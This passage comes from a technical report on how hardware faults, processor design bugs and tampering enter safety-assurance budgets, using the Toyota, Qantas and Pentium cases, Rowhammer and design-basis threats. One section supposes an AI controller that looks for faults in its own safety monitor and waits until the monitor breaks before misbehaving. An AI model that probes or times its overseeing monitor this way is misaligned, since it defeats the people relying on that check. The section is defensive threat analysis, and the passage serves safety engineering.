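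According to Barr, the remaining protection had gaps. A watchdog timer, which restarts a processor that has hung, did not detect the loss of most individual tasks. The monitoring chip could detect a disagreement about the brake, but if the driver was already braking when the task stopped, the driver might have to release the pedal before the chip acted. Tests on real cars confirmed that deliberately stopping the task caused a loss of throttle control.

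Toyota's engineers had protected many variables by keeping a second copy of each. Barr testified that they had not copied the operating system's internal data or the variable that held the final throttle command. He also said that NASA had believed the main processor's memory could detect and correct errors, but that the 2005 Camry's memory could not. If he was right, part of NASA's reassurance depended on a hardware assumption that was false for this car.

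Philip Koopman, whose objection to bootstrapping appeared earlier, also testified for the plaintiffs. He argued that the design had single points of failure and that Toyota's development process fell short of accepted safety practice.

Toyota blamed driver error, but the jury found against the company and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. A civil jury only has to decide which explanation is more likely, so its verdict does not establish the cause scientifically.

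### How likely was a flipped bit?

Barr's tests showed what would happen if a particular bit changed, but not how often that happens. The beam results for the Trikarenos chip give a rough estimate, although the rate for a chip from 2005 could easily differ by a factor of ten. At ground level, each bit of the Trikarenos chip's memory flips at a rate of about 1.4 × 10^-13 per hour. At that rate, if a million cars each ran for 400 hours a year, a particle would flip a particular bit in one of the cars about once in 18,000 years. If each car had 100 equally dangerous bits, a particle would flip one of them about once in 180 years across all the cars.

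Particle strikes are therefore a poor explanation for a large number of complaints, and an unlikely one for any single crash. Barr also described software faults that could corrupt the same memory. One was stack overflow, in which the area for temporary data outgrows its space and overwrites neighbouring data. Toyota had calculated that the program would use at most 41% of the stack, but Barr put the maximum at 94%, without counting functions that called themselves. The processor had no memory protection to prevent such an overflow from corrupting other data.

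A software fault of this kind is systematic, so it has no natural failure rate. Nobody reproduced a full sequence in which ordinary driving corrupted the bit and opened the throttle. A changed bit in working memory would normally be lost when the car lost power, so examining the wreck could not show whether the bit had been corrupted.

NASA's substantial search found no electronic cause, and Barr showed that the design lacked protection against a fault it should have tolerated. Neither showed whether a bit flip or a software bug had caused an actual crash.

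### Requirements or verification?

In all three cases, the argument is about a fault outside the pattern the designers had planned for. The Qantas computers could handle one spike but not two 1.2 seconds apart. L104 apparently could not handle some corruption of its data. The Camry's software protected many variables, but not the bits that kept its tasks running.

Bloomfield and Rushby claim that modern aircraft accidents come from bad requirements, not from failures of verification. Whether Flight 72 fits this claim depends on which document counts as the specification. It fits if the requirement was the algorithm itself, since the ATSB describes the problem as a design limitation, and a proof that the code implemented the 1.2-second hold correctly would presumably have succeeded. But if the requirement was that no single unit should be able to push the nose down dangerously, the algorithm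 violated it and verification did not catch the violation.

Engineers could have checked the broader requirement with the methods described earlier, by letting one unit send any value at any moment and using a model checker to search for a dangerous command that could follow. The algorithm was small enough that the tool would probably have found the two spikes, even without a description of mixed-up labels or particles. But somebody would first have had to decide, when writing the requirements, that a faulty unit might send anything.

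If Barr was right, the Toyota evidence points more towards a failure of verification than towards wrong requirements. The engineers evidently knew that memory could become corrupted, since they kept second copies of many variables. A systematic check would have shown whether every dangerous variable had one. It is too early to say which kind of failure occurred in the JetBlue case. Verification failed if Airbus's own rules required protection that L104 lacked, whereas the requirements were wrong if the safety analysis never identified the new data as critical.

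The monitor in the running example could fail in the same way as the Qantas computers. Its theorem guarantees a shutdown command for every reading beyond the limit, but the program can act only on the number it receives. If a faulty sensor unit sends a pressure of 60 labelled as a temperature while the real temperature is 95 degrees, the monitor does nothing and the theorem remains true. Adding the sensor's failure rate to the budget would cover this only if the estimate included wrong values that look valid. On Flight 72, the data unit met its target for undetected failures and the software had no failure rate, so no figure described how the software would respond to bad data from the unit.

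## Can a processor's design bugs be given a failure rate?

A processor can compute wrongly even without worn parts or particle strikes, because its designers may have made a mistake. Chip makers publish the mistakes they know about as errata. These design bugs belong in P(A), but they have no obvious failure rate.

### Every copy has the same bug

According to a chip maker's notice reproduced in MIT course slides, engineers should assume that every erratum listed for a chip revision is present on all devices of that revision. Three identical processors that run the same program on the same readings will therefore produce the same wrong output, and a voter will accept it. An erratum that depends on rare internal timing might affect only one of three unsynchronised processors, but a designer can't rely on that.

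Dissimilar processors, like those in the Boeing 777, protect against design bugs only if their designs are separate. *ReFuzz* (2025) reports that three open RISC-V processors, Rocket Core, BOOMv3 and BOOMv4, share a bug that makes them miscount completed instructions in certain cases. All three contain the same module. An assessor who gives credit for using different processors should therefore ask where each part of their designs came from.

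### The Pentium's missing table entries

Intel released the Pentium in 1993 with a new, faster method of division. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, noticed that his Pentium sometimes gave wrong reciprocals. Intel eventually agreed to replace every affected chip, at a cost of $475 million.

The Pentium's division method finds one digit of the answer at a time, like long division on paper. It works in base 4 and allows the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so a later negative digit can correct one that is slightly too large. To choose each digit, the chip looks up the first few bits of the divisor and of the current remainder in a table of 2,048 cells. Five cells held 0 instead of 2, an error too large for later digits to correct.

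*Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the table from the chip's transistors. To save time, the circuit postpones some carries when it subtracts, so a lookup can land one cell below the correct one. The table has to allow for this, but Intel apparently put one boundary in the wrong place. That left out 16 entries, though 11 of the omissions had no effect. Intel blamed a script that failed to copy some entries into the circuit.

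Robert Colwell, the architect of a later Intel processor, gave a different account, in which engineers shrank the table relying on a faulty proof and testers trusted that proof. His account is doubtful because he wrote that the table came from the earlier 486 processor, which did not use a table for division. If he were right, this would be an example of a wrong proof causing a hardware bug.

Only about one random division in 9 billion goes wrong, because reaching a bad cell takes an unlikely series of carries. If divisions used all the cells equally often, about one lookup in 400 would hit a bad one. For the affected numbers, however, the error is certain. Affected Pentiums always gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382 when dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727.

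### Once in 27,000 years or once in 24 days?

Intel estimated that an average spreadsheet user would meet the bug once in 27,000 years. IBM Research (1994) put it at once in 24 days, and IBM stopped selling Pentium computers. The two companies agreed about what was wrong with the chip but made different assumptions about its use:

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division is wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
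| Divisions per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |
| Equivalent failure rate | 4 FIT | 1.7 million FIT |

Intel treated all bit patterns as equally likely. IBM pointed out that ordinary arithmetic produces dangerous divisors much more often than chance would. For example, a computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 displays 3.0 but stores a number slightly below 3, whose binary form contains a long string of ones. IBM added and subtracted random amounts of money and found that between one in 300 and one in 2,000 of the results were dangerous divisors. It took one in 1,000 as typical and assumed that one in 100,000 numerators would cause an error when divided by such a number. Multiplying these rates gives one error in 100 million divisions.

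This accounts for a factor of 90. The other factor, 4,200, comes from the number of divisions. IBM assumed 15 minutes of recalculation a day at about 5,000 divisions a second. Most of the gap therefore comes from how many divisions people are assumed to do rather than which numbers they use.

IBM's average of one error in 24 days does not describe individual users well, because recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions. A user whose sheet contains no dangerous pair could recalculate it for years without an error, while a user whose sheet contains one would get the same error every time. IBM also sold a competing processor, and *Intel's $475 million error* considers IBM's analysis contrived because apparently only Nicely noticed the bug in actual use. But most of the errors were in the ninth or tenth digit, and *The Pentium Problem* reports that many critics observed that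 users could not tell whether they had met the bug without repeating their calculations on another computer.

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, found that the Pentium bug's error rate ranged from one in 40 billion divisions for random numbers to one in a few thousand for especially vulnerable applications, according to Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*. These rates differ by a factor of about ten million on the same chip.

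A design bug's failure rate therefore applies to only one usage profile, or stream of inputs. Suppose the monitor in the running example runs on an early Pentium and divides each sensor reading by a calibration constant. With most constants, no reading would ever trigger the bug. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* estimates that with 2.9999995, about one value in 200,000 would. At ten varied readings a second, the monitor would make an error about every six hours. A technician could raise the failure rate from zero to this level by recalibrating the sensor, without touching the chip. The error would probably be too small to matter if the temperature limit had a reasonable margin, so its effect again depends on the program.

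### What published errata show

Design bugs like the famous Pentium bug are not unusual. Sarangi wrote in 2007 that manufacturers discover tens or even hundreds of design errors in almost every modern processor after it ships.

*RemembERR* is a database of the errata published for Intel Core and AMD processors between 2008 and 2022. Its creators collected 2,563 entries and merged the duplicates, leaving 1,128 distinct bugs. Two researchers then independently classified each bug's triggers, circumstances and effects, and discussed every disagreement.

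The study found that 49% of the bugs need at least two different types of trigger. The most common triggers were changes to configuration registers, changes of power state, and throttling to save power. Over two thirds of the bugs occur in virtual machines or need a special processor mode reserved for system management. Ordinary tests can easily miss such combinations. *ISAAC* (2025) warns that a design may not work correctly even when tests cover nearly all of it, because coverage measures which parts of the design the tests exercised, not which sequences of events.

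Intel's 2,057 entries describe 743 distinct bugs, so each bug appears nearly three times on average. Some of this repetition occurs within single documents, but some bugs persisted through 11 generations of processors. AMD's 506 entries describe 385 distinct bugs. A new generation can therefore inherit bugs, some of which its maker may already know about.

The vendors suggested no workaround for 35.9% of the Intel bugs and 28.1% of the AMD bugs. These figures don't measure how many bugs were never fixed, because a maker can correct a later revision without offering a workaround for chips already sold, and a workaround leaves the faulty circuit in place. *From Silicon to Boot Code* (Mastora and Sullivan, 2026) describes how engineers must write each firmware workaround by hand and reapply it to every affected product.

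Processor makers can repair some bugs by updating microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. AMD did this in August 2022 for a bug that could make its Zen 2 processors discard changes to certain registers. Ormandy notes in *XSAVES Instruction May Fail to Save XMM Registers* that the effects vary with the workload. The bug could cause silent data corruption on a chip with no physical defect, so an operator who finds a wrong result can't assume that replacing the chip will help.

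Newer tools continue to find bugs quickly. *VSpector* (2026) checked two RISC-V processors against 5,685 rules from their specifications and found 73 bugs, 42 of them previously unknown. Some of the new bugs could defeat a verified monitor. In six, a legal instruction produced a wrong result or state change, and in eight, the processor lost an interrupt or responded late or wrongly to an exceptional event.

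### Estimating the bugs that nobody has found

Engineers can check a known erratum against the monitor's program and show that the program never triggers it. The budget then has to cover only unknown bugs. Let d be the probability that the chip's design contains an unknown bug that the monitor's program could trigger. Leaving tampering aside, the hardware term becomes

P(A) ≤ λt + q + d

where λt covers random faults and q covers a defect in the individual chip. Unlike λt, d does not grow with hours of use. It also differs from q when an operator has many monitors. If q is 10^-3, a fleet of 1,000 monitors will contain about one defective chip on average. If d is 10^-3, there is one chance in 1,000 that all of the monitors have the same dangerous bug.

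This d is a probability of imperfection applied to a chip. It has to refer to one program, because the probability that a large commercial processor contains any design bug is practically 1. According to MIT course slides, the Pentium 4's design contained about 8,000 bugs. If checks had caught 99% of them, about 80 would have remained.

A small, fixed program is less likely to be able to trigger a design bug, especially if it uses no virtual machines and never changes power state. But nobody has measured how many bugs remain undiscovered or the chance that the program can trigger each one, and the estimate needs both numbers. If 20 bugs remain and the chance is 1 in 1,000 for each, then d, the probability that the program can trigger at least one of them, is at most 2%. The main objection to this method is that an assessor could defend a figure ten times higher or lower equally well.

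A growth model could supply the number of undiscovered bugs. Engineers developed these models for software, where the rate of discovery usually falls as the remaining bugs become scarcer. One common form supposes that a product starts with N bugs and that people have found

N × (1 − e^(−bt))

of them by time t, where b describes how quickly people find them. The MIT slides cite 136 errata for one set of processors over four years, about three a month. Suppose 100 of these had appeared in the first two years and 36 in the next two. The model would then give N as 156, with 20 bugs still to find. If the split had been 75 and 61, N would be about 400, with more than 260 still to find.

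Discovery dates are also poor evidence about reliability. They depend on when vendors choose to publish, and on how hard people look and with what tools, as the sudden appearance of 42 new bugs in *VSpector* illustrates. More seriously, the model predicts how many bugs all users and researchers together will discover, whereas the budget must include the chance that one of those bugs affects this monitor. That chance could differ greatly between two chips with the same number of remaining bugs.

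Service experience seems more promising, because popular chips accumulate so many hours of use. By the rule of three, three billion hours without a failure would support a rate of at most 10^-9 per hour at 95% confidence. A million chips running continuously would reach that total in about four months, whereas any single safety program is unlikely to reach it.

However, nearly all those hours were spent running other programs. Millions of hours of word processing would have provided no evidence about the Pentium's division table, and they provide equally little about a monitor's shutdown routine. Hours from identical monitors are much better evidence, but a thousand monitors would have to run for ten years to show a rate below about 3 × 10^-8 per hour, and few of those hours would include the dangerous readings the monitor is meant to detect. The record also has to include failures that users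 did not notice or did not trace to the processor.

For a large commercial processor, none of these methods yields a value of d that an assessor could defend to within a factor of ten, but combining them can help. A service record on the same program can put an upper bound on how often a bug causes failures in normal conditions, and tests with simulated emergencies can cover some of the other conditions. The assessor would then enter d as a judgement and state how much the total depends on it.

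### What aviation regulators ask for instead

*AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), which the European regulator EASA developed jointly with the FAA, covers complex commercial processors. It treats verifying every configuration of such a processor as impractical, and it does not require a probability that the design is wrong.

Instead, the manufacturer of the aircraft equipment has to obtain the chip's errata, assess those relevant to the intended use, and verify a defence against each. It must also identify how the functions it uses could fail, including failures they could share, and pass this to the system safety assessment. For the two highest assurance levels, A and B, it must also consider how mature the chip is, show that unused functions cannot disturb those in use, and provide for accidental changes to critical settings. When a company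 buys a ready-made circuit design for its own chip, EASA also considers service experience, but only for that company's specific use.

Processors with several cores need further work because programs on different cores compete for memory and connections, so a program may take much longer than it does alone. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) covers this in Europe, and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) covers it in the United States. For levels A and B, applicants must find every way programs could interfere with each other, verify the defences against this interference, and show that each program finishes in time when all of them are running. The FAA prefers tests on the real chip to simulations because the mechanisms are proprietary. Its guidance excludes simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several programs at once, because regulators and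 industry do not yet understand it well enough.

The FAA also warns that features of these chips may contain unintended functionality. It suggests a "safety net", independent of the processor, that detects and contains failures whatever their cause. The monitor in the running example is a safety net for the controller. If the monitor ran on another core of the controller's chip, one design bug could disable both.

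These requirements are sensible because they direct effort to bugs that engineers can identify and to defences that do not depend on knowing the bug. But meeting them does not establish a value for d, so an assessor who wants a total failure probability has to supply one.

### What chip makers prove

After the Pentium bug, chip makers began to use formal verification widely for floating-point arithmetic. Intel applied it to the Pentium 4, and by 2008 had made it the main way of checking the part of its Core i7 processors that executes instructions. Arithmetic suits formal proof because the right answer can be stated exactly and there are far too many pairs of numbers to test them all.

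The errata in *RemembERR* come from the period after this change and mostly concern parts of the processor other than arithmetic. *ISAAC* gives the example of a 12th-generation Intel processor that could, in rare conditions, save a pointer to floating-point data incorrectly. Power management, virtual machines and the interactions between cores are harder to specify completely than arithmetic, and chip makers still depend heavily on simulation and testing for them.

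Engineers can try to formally verify the whole core of a small processor. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) describes a proof effort that revealed around 30 bugs in a core with added security features. Nearly all were in the added features, and some were exploitable. Many of the more interesting bugs appeared only when several instructions interacted. The original Ibex core had fewer problems, which suggests that d depends strongly on how much of a design is new.

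Such proofs do not cover every failure. Early copies of Intel's 386 processor sometimes multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed, because the physical layout left too little electrical margin. A proof about the chip's logic would not have revealed this. Such proofs can also miss bugs that affect only speed. *Performance Verification of the AmpereOne CPU Core* (2026) describes a bug that made the processor predict branches badly in operating-system code. The results were still correct, but the delay could have made a monitor miss a strict deadline. The engineers had overlooked the bug because their early tests covered mainly user programs.

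A proof of functional correctness also does not rule out leaks of secret data. heise online's *Intel* reports that in 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich found a flaw in the branch prediction of Intel processors that let an attacker read passwords despite existing protections. A processor can leak secrets this way while executing every instruction correctly.

The monitor could run on a small verified core or a popular commercial chip. The small core has less logic that could contain bugs and a proof that covers most of it, but usually a short service record. The commercial chip has billions of hours of service and a long public list of errata, but no proof of the whole design. For a short program that needs little speed, the small core is probably better, because the program's owner can connect its proof to the processor's and doesn't have to guess how many of the bugs in a much larger design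 the program could trigger.

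## Can tampering be given a probability?

A person who tampers with hardware chooses a fault for its effect, whereas particles, defects and design bugs cause faults regardless of how much harm results. Suppose an event in a fault tree would happen by chance once in 10^15 hours. An analyst can normally ignore it, because it is a million times rarer than aviation's limit for a catastrophe, but its natural rate is irrelevant if somebody can cause it on purpose.

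In the running example, one flipped bit can raise the monitor's limit from 90 degrees to 218. A particle would flip that bit about once in 800 million years at the rate implied by the Trikarenos beam tests, but an attacker would probably try to flip that bit first.

### Attempts and successes

Security analysts often split the risk of an attack into factors, as Ezell, Bennett and colleagues do in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010):

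risk = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × consequence

Engineers can attack their own product to gather evidence about whether an attack would succeed. Evidence about whether anyone will attempt an attack has to come from knowledge of people's motives, intentions and abilities, and Ezell and colleagues report broad agreement that the probability of an attempt is the hardest factor to estimate. Experts find it easier to say which of two attacks is more likely than to give either a probability. A ranking can guide spending, but engineers can't add it to a failure rate.

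Even the chance of success depends on who is attacking. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, consider an attacker who waits for a good opportunity. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Against the same defences, an attacker who picks a random day succeeds half the time, while one who waits for a day when the chance is at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time, after about ten days on average.

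### Hidden circuits

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) notes that people can insert one during design or manufacture, and that it may stay dormant during ordinary production tests. It typically has a trigger that detects a rare condition and a payload that then leaks data, blocks a function or corrupts a result. If the condition is one particular 64-bit number, testing a billion random numbers a second would take nearly 600 years, on average, to find it.

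A formal proof about the chip's design can reveal a Trojan that violates the specification if it is already in the design that the engineers verify, but not a change made later in the factory. Such proofs also take a lot of resources for large designs, so many researchers train software to recognise suspicious circuits instead.

Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband tested three of these detectors in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025). They trained the detectors on a public collection of small circuits, then ran them on seven larger designs with up to 1.78 million nodes. One detector could not process the four largest designs. On the second design, it did no better than chance in the rarest 1% of the circuit, where Trojans are most likely to be hidden. The best detector worked on six designs, with an overall accuracy of 49% to 70%. It highlighted parts of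 the affected regions but did not locate the exact trigger.

The inserted circuits imitated Trojans without doing any harm, so real Trojans might be easier or harder to find. The researchers also helped develop the two better detectors, so they are unlikely to have chosen the test to make those detectors look bad. False alarms would be a problem even for a much better detector. If it wrongly flagged one harmless node in a thousand, engineers would have to investigate about 1,800 harmless nodes in the largest design.

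Scores on the public collection can be misleadingly high. The collection contains several versions of the same circuit, each with a different Trojan. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* points out that a random split therefore puts the same circuit in both the training and the test data.

Another approach is to check the processor while it runs. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) measured how often such a checker missed a Trojan in 10,000 randomly generated activations. The measured miss rate is a sound estimate for random activations, but an attacker who knew which activations the checker missed would use only those, raising the rate to 100%.

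### Forced errors and Rowhammer

A person with access to a working machine can also cause an error by disturbing it from outside, for instance through its power supply. Voting among three processors may not help, because somebody who can disturb one may well be able to disturb two.

Rowhammer needs no physical access. It exploits DRAM, the main memory of ordinary computers, which stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows, and the computer has to open a whole row to read any part of it. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds.

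Opening a row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. Normally the next refresh repairs the damage. But if a program opens the same row tens of thousands of times before then, bits in a neighbouring row can flip. A variant called RowPress keeps a row open for a long time and can also flip bits, with fewer openings.

The xv6 theorem assumes that bits in memory never flip by themselves, but Rowhammer lets software flip bits without writing to them. The program reads only memory that it is allowed to read, and every instruction does what the processor's specification requires, yet the flipped bits may belong to another program or to the operating system. Researchers first described the effect in 2014. As *Thunderhammer* (2025) recounts, Seaborn and Dullien showed a year later that an ordinary program could use it to gain control of the operating system. Others have since produced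 the effect from virtual machines and web browsers.

Memory makers have added defences, but these have not lasted well. According to *TFL* (2026), the first successful attack on DDR5, a recent generation of memory, worked on only one of ten modules. Researchers later found a way around the defences and could flip bits reliably.

Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues show in *DiscoRD* (2026) why it is hard to set a safe limit. Many defences refresh a row early once its neighbours have been opened a certain number of times, so designers need to know how many of these openings a row can withstand. Manufacturers do not publish this threshold, and it is lower in newer chips. The researchers measured the threshold of each of 317,985 rows 1,000 times, using 212 DDR4 chips. The thresholds changed unpredictably, and the weakest row in one measurement could be the 213th weakest in another.

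They then modelled memory whose defences rely on a single measurement. With error correction alone, the model predicted an uncorrectable error as often as every 14,200 hours, or about 70,000 FIT. Checking all the rows roughly every 65 hours, and allowing a much larger safety margin for any row that had already failed, reduced this to one every 18.4 million hours, or 54 FIT. These errors arise only when something repeatedly opens the neighbouring rows, so the figures help to estimate how likely tampering is to succeed if someone attempts it, but not how likely an attempt is.

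The monitor can avoid Rowhammer by keeping its program and data in the processor's on-chip static memory, which does not store bits as leaking charge. If it needs DRAM, it should not share that memory with the controller or run anyone else's software.

### Adding a subjective probability to the total

Ezell and colleagues argue that experts should estimate the probability of an attack despite the difficulty, because governments already act on uncertain intelligence and people can agree on a phrase while meaning different probabilities. In 1951, American analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, meant a 65% chance, but his colleagues had agreed to the phrase with chances from 20% to 80% in mind. Ezell and colleagues accept that attackers adapt, and recommend reassessing the probabilities after each new defence.

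Brown and Cox reply that estimating the probability of an attack can change that probability. An attacker who learns how the defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences there, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. The attacks the defender considered most likely would then not happen.

Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. An analyst would expect the attacker to choose B and would defend only against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it won't and the attacker will switch to A. Dividing the defences between A and B would then save 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B. Depending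 on what the attacker can research, the probability that the attacker chooses A is 0%, 30% or 40%, and the defender may have no way to tell which.

For the monitor, suppose experts put the chance of an attempt in any year at 1 in 1,000 and the chance that it succeeds at 1 in 10. The product is 10^-4, compared with 9 × 10^-4 for random faults in a chip rated at 100 FIT. But if the experts could have defended 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000 equally well as the chance of an attempt, the product could be anywhere from 10^-2 to 10^-6, and tampering could either make up most of the total or hardly affect it.

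An assessor can avoid guessing how likely an attack is by assuming that someone will try one. The probability of tampering is then the probability that the attack succeeds, and keeping it below 10^-5 would require evidence that fewer than one attack in 100,000 works. Random trials can't provide that evidence, because attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

### Stating which attackers the monitor must withstand

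Nuclear security uses a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, instead of a probability of attack. This description, called a design-basis threat, sets out the attackers' type, number and abilities. It has been part of American regulations since 1979, and the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, requires plants to defend against it "with high assurance".

The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) explains how a country can describe the attackers its nuclear sites should be protected against. Officials collect intelligence about possible attackers and select those able to cause unacceptable harm. They then adjust the description for policy reasons, such as cost or caution, and adapt it to the site. The guide's template covers the number of attackers, whether an insider helps them and whether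 they can influence the supply chain. The operator has to defend against attackers up to a certain strength, and the state is mainly responsible for stronger ones. The guide suggests reviewing the description every 12 to 18 months.

American courts have considered whether a regulator can analyse an attack without a probability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had declined to study the environmental effects of an attack on a storage site at Diablo Canyon in California, partly because the likelihood was "not quantifiable". In 2006 a federal appeals court found this unreasonable (the ruling is on Justia). It held that the NRC could assess likely weapons, methods and weaknesses without a numerical probability, and already did so elsewhere. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) reports that a different appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about the NRC's duty in 2009.

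After the first ruling, NRC staff analysed scenarios they considered plausible. According to ELR's *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011), they judged that the probability of an attack was not readily quantifiable but could be "qualitatively assessed to be acceptable". Outsiders can't easily check such a judgement, especially because the NRC keeps most of its threat analysis secret.

A design-basis threat for the monitor might be an attacker who controls all the controller's software and can send the monitor any readings, but can't touch the monitor's processor or alter it before delivery. This works like a fault model, except that it lists what a person can do. It suits formal proof because a theorem that covers every possible input remains true when an attacker chooses the inputs, whereas a failure rate measured on ordinary inputs does not. But an attacker who controls the sensor can report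 a safe temperature while the equipment overheats, so the threat description has to specify which readings can be trusted.

The remaining risk is an attacker who does not fit the description. As with assumption coverage, somebody has to decide what to leave out, and cost may influence the decision. The IAEA guide warns that defences designed only for known threats might fail against future ones.

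### Grading the effort

Evaluators rate smartcards, which hold secrets such as bank keys, by how hard they are to attack. They look for attacks that break the card and give each one points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), they score finding an attack and carrying it out separately, then add the two scores. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), a total of 15 points or less earns no rating, 16 to 20 means the card resists attackers with "Basic" potential, and 31 or more means it resists those with "High" potential.

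This method uses evidence that engineers can collect, and it focuses on the easiest attack instead of the average one. For the monitor, it could show whether moving the limit into protected memory makes tampering harder, or whether an attacker could simply replace the sensor.

A grade covers only the attacks its evaluators considered. FMV, Sweden's certification body, notes that an evaluation against Basic attackers would not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. A grade can also become outdated even if the product doesn't change. Finding an attack may take experts months, but once someone publishes a program that performs it, far less skilled people can repeat it on every identical monitor.

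The grade and the design-basis threat work well together because the threat sets how strong an attacker the monitor must resist, and the evaluation tests whether any known attack is within that attacker's reach. The numerical total can then cover faults, defects and bugs, on the stated condition that nobody stronger tampers with the monitor. This is less satisfying than a single probability, but it avoids hiding a guess about tampering attempts in a sum of measured rates.

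### When the controller itself may look for faults

The controller in the running example might be a capable AI. Bloomfield and Rushby propose design-basis threats for AI systems, though they warn that it may be difficult to list enough of them. They consider resilience to unlisted threats a much harder problem than resilience to listed ones. They do not discuss an AI that searches for hardware faults in its own monitor.

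Such a search would weaken the earlier bound of 10^-5. That bound is the product of the controller's pfd, 10^-3, and the monitor's pnp, 10^-2, and it holds only if the controller's failures are unrelated to the monitor's flaws. If the controller could find a flaw and misbehaved only after finding one, the bound would rise a thousandfold to the pnp alone, 10^-2.

Random hardware failures would matter more too. At 100 FIT with yearly tests, the monitor's processor has a pfd of 4.4 × 10^-4, but the chance that it breaks at some point in ten years is about 0.9%, or 20 times as high. A controller that could detect when the monitor had stopped working could wait for that moment, like the patient attacker Brown and Cox describe.

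These calculations do not show that any AI would behave this way, and the chance that one would is another attempt probability that nobody has measured. The IAEA guide, written for human adversaries, recommends considering a design-basis threat when an adversary is highly capable but its intention is unknown. It also advises caution about excluding such an adversary because it seems to have no motive. Applying this advice to the monitor would mean assuming that the controller might look for faults and limiting what the controller could find or change. The monitor would need its own processor, memory and sensors, and the controller should have no way to learn when the monitor is broken or under test.

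## Does a verified property of a neural network survive bit flips?

In the running example, only the monitor has a proof, because the controller is too complex to prove much about. But researchers can prove limited facts about neural networks, so a safety argument might also include a theorem about the controller. A network's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, which are numbers stored in memory. The theorem is about those exact numbers, so it may no longer apply if even one bit flips.

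### What the theorem covers

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. A verification tool takes a network N, a region R of possible inputs and a condition C, and tries to prove that

for every input x in R, the output N(x) satisfies C

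Suppose a network has a single neuron that computes 0.5a − 0.25b, where a and b range from 0 to 1. The output is highest when a is 1 and b is 0, so it never exceeds 0.5, and a tool can prove that it stays below 0.6.

For larger networks, many tools calculate a range for each neuron and pass these ranges from layer to layer. The ranges are often too wide, so a tool may fail to prove a property that is true. Exact methods avoid this problem but take much longer. In the field's annual contest in 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

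The theorem can fail to describe the running network even when no bit has flipped. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers bound the output of an ideal network with exact arithmetic, whereas a real computer rounds at every step and its result depends on the order in which it adds the numbers. They built networks that detect these differences and change their behaviour, which misled every verifier they tested. An ordinary network is not designed to do this, but an assurance case still needs evidence that rounding can't break the property.

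### One bit in one weight

Many AI models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If the exponent bits represent the whole number E and the fraction bits represent F, the value is

± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

For the weight 0.5, the exponent bits are 01111110, which is 126, and the fraction bits are all zero. The table shows what each possible flip does to this weight in the one-neuron network:

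| Flipped bit | New weight | Is the output still always below 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | Yes |
| Top exponent bit | 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38 | No |
| Any of the next six exponent bits | 0.125 or less | Yes |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | No |
| Either of the top two fraction bits | 0.75 or 0.625 | No |
| Any of the other five fraction bits | Between 0.503 and 0.563 | Yes |

The property still holds after 12 of the 16 flips, but the original theorem covers none of them. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by less than 1%.

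*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu et al., 2026) gives the general rule for exponent bits. If the lowest exponent bit is bit 0, flipping bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. For the top bit, the factor is 2^128. This bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical network. Flipping it can therefore make nearly any weight enormous or even infinite, so one flipped exponent bit may do more harm than a thousand flipped fraction bits. A random flip in a 16-bit weight has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit.

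Quantised networks limit this damage by storing each weight as a small whole number of steps. With 8-bit weights, designers usually choose the step size so that the largest weight in a layer is 127 steps. The worst error comes from flipping the sign bit, which moves a weight by 128 steps, for instance from 85 to −43. The error is therefore about as large as the layer's largest weight, instead of 10^38 times larger. However, the step size is also stored in memory, usually as a floating-point number, and an error in it would rescale many weights at once.

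### Flips in image and language models

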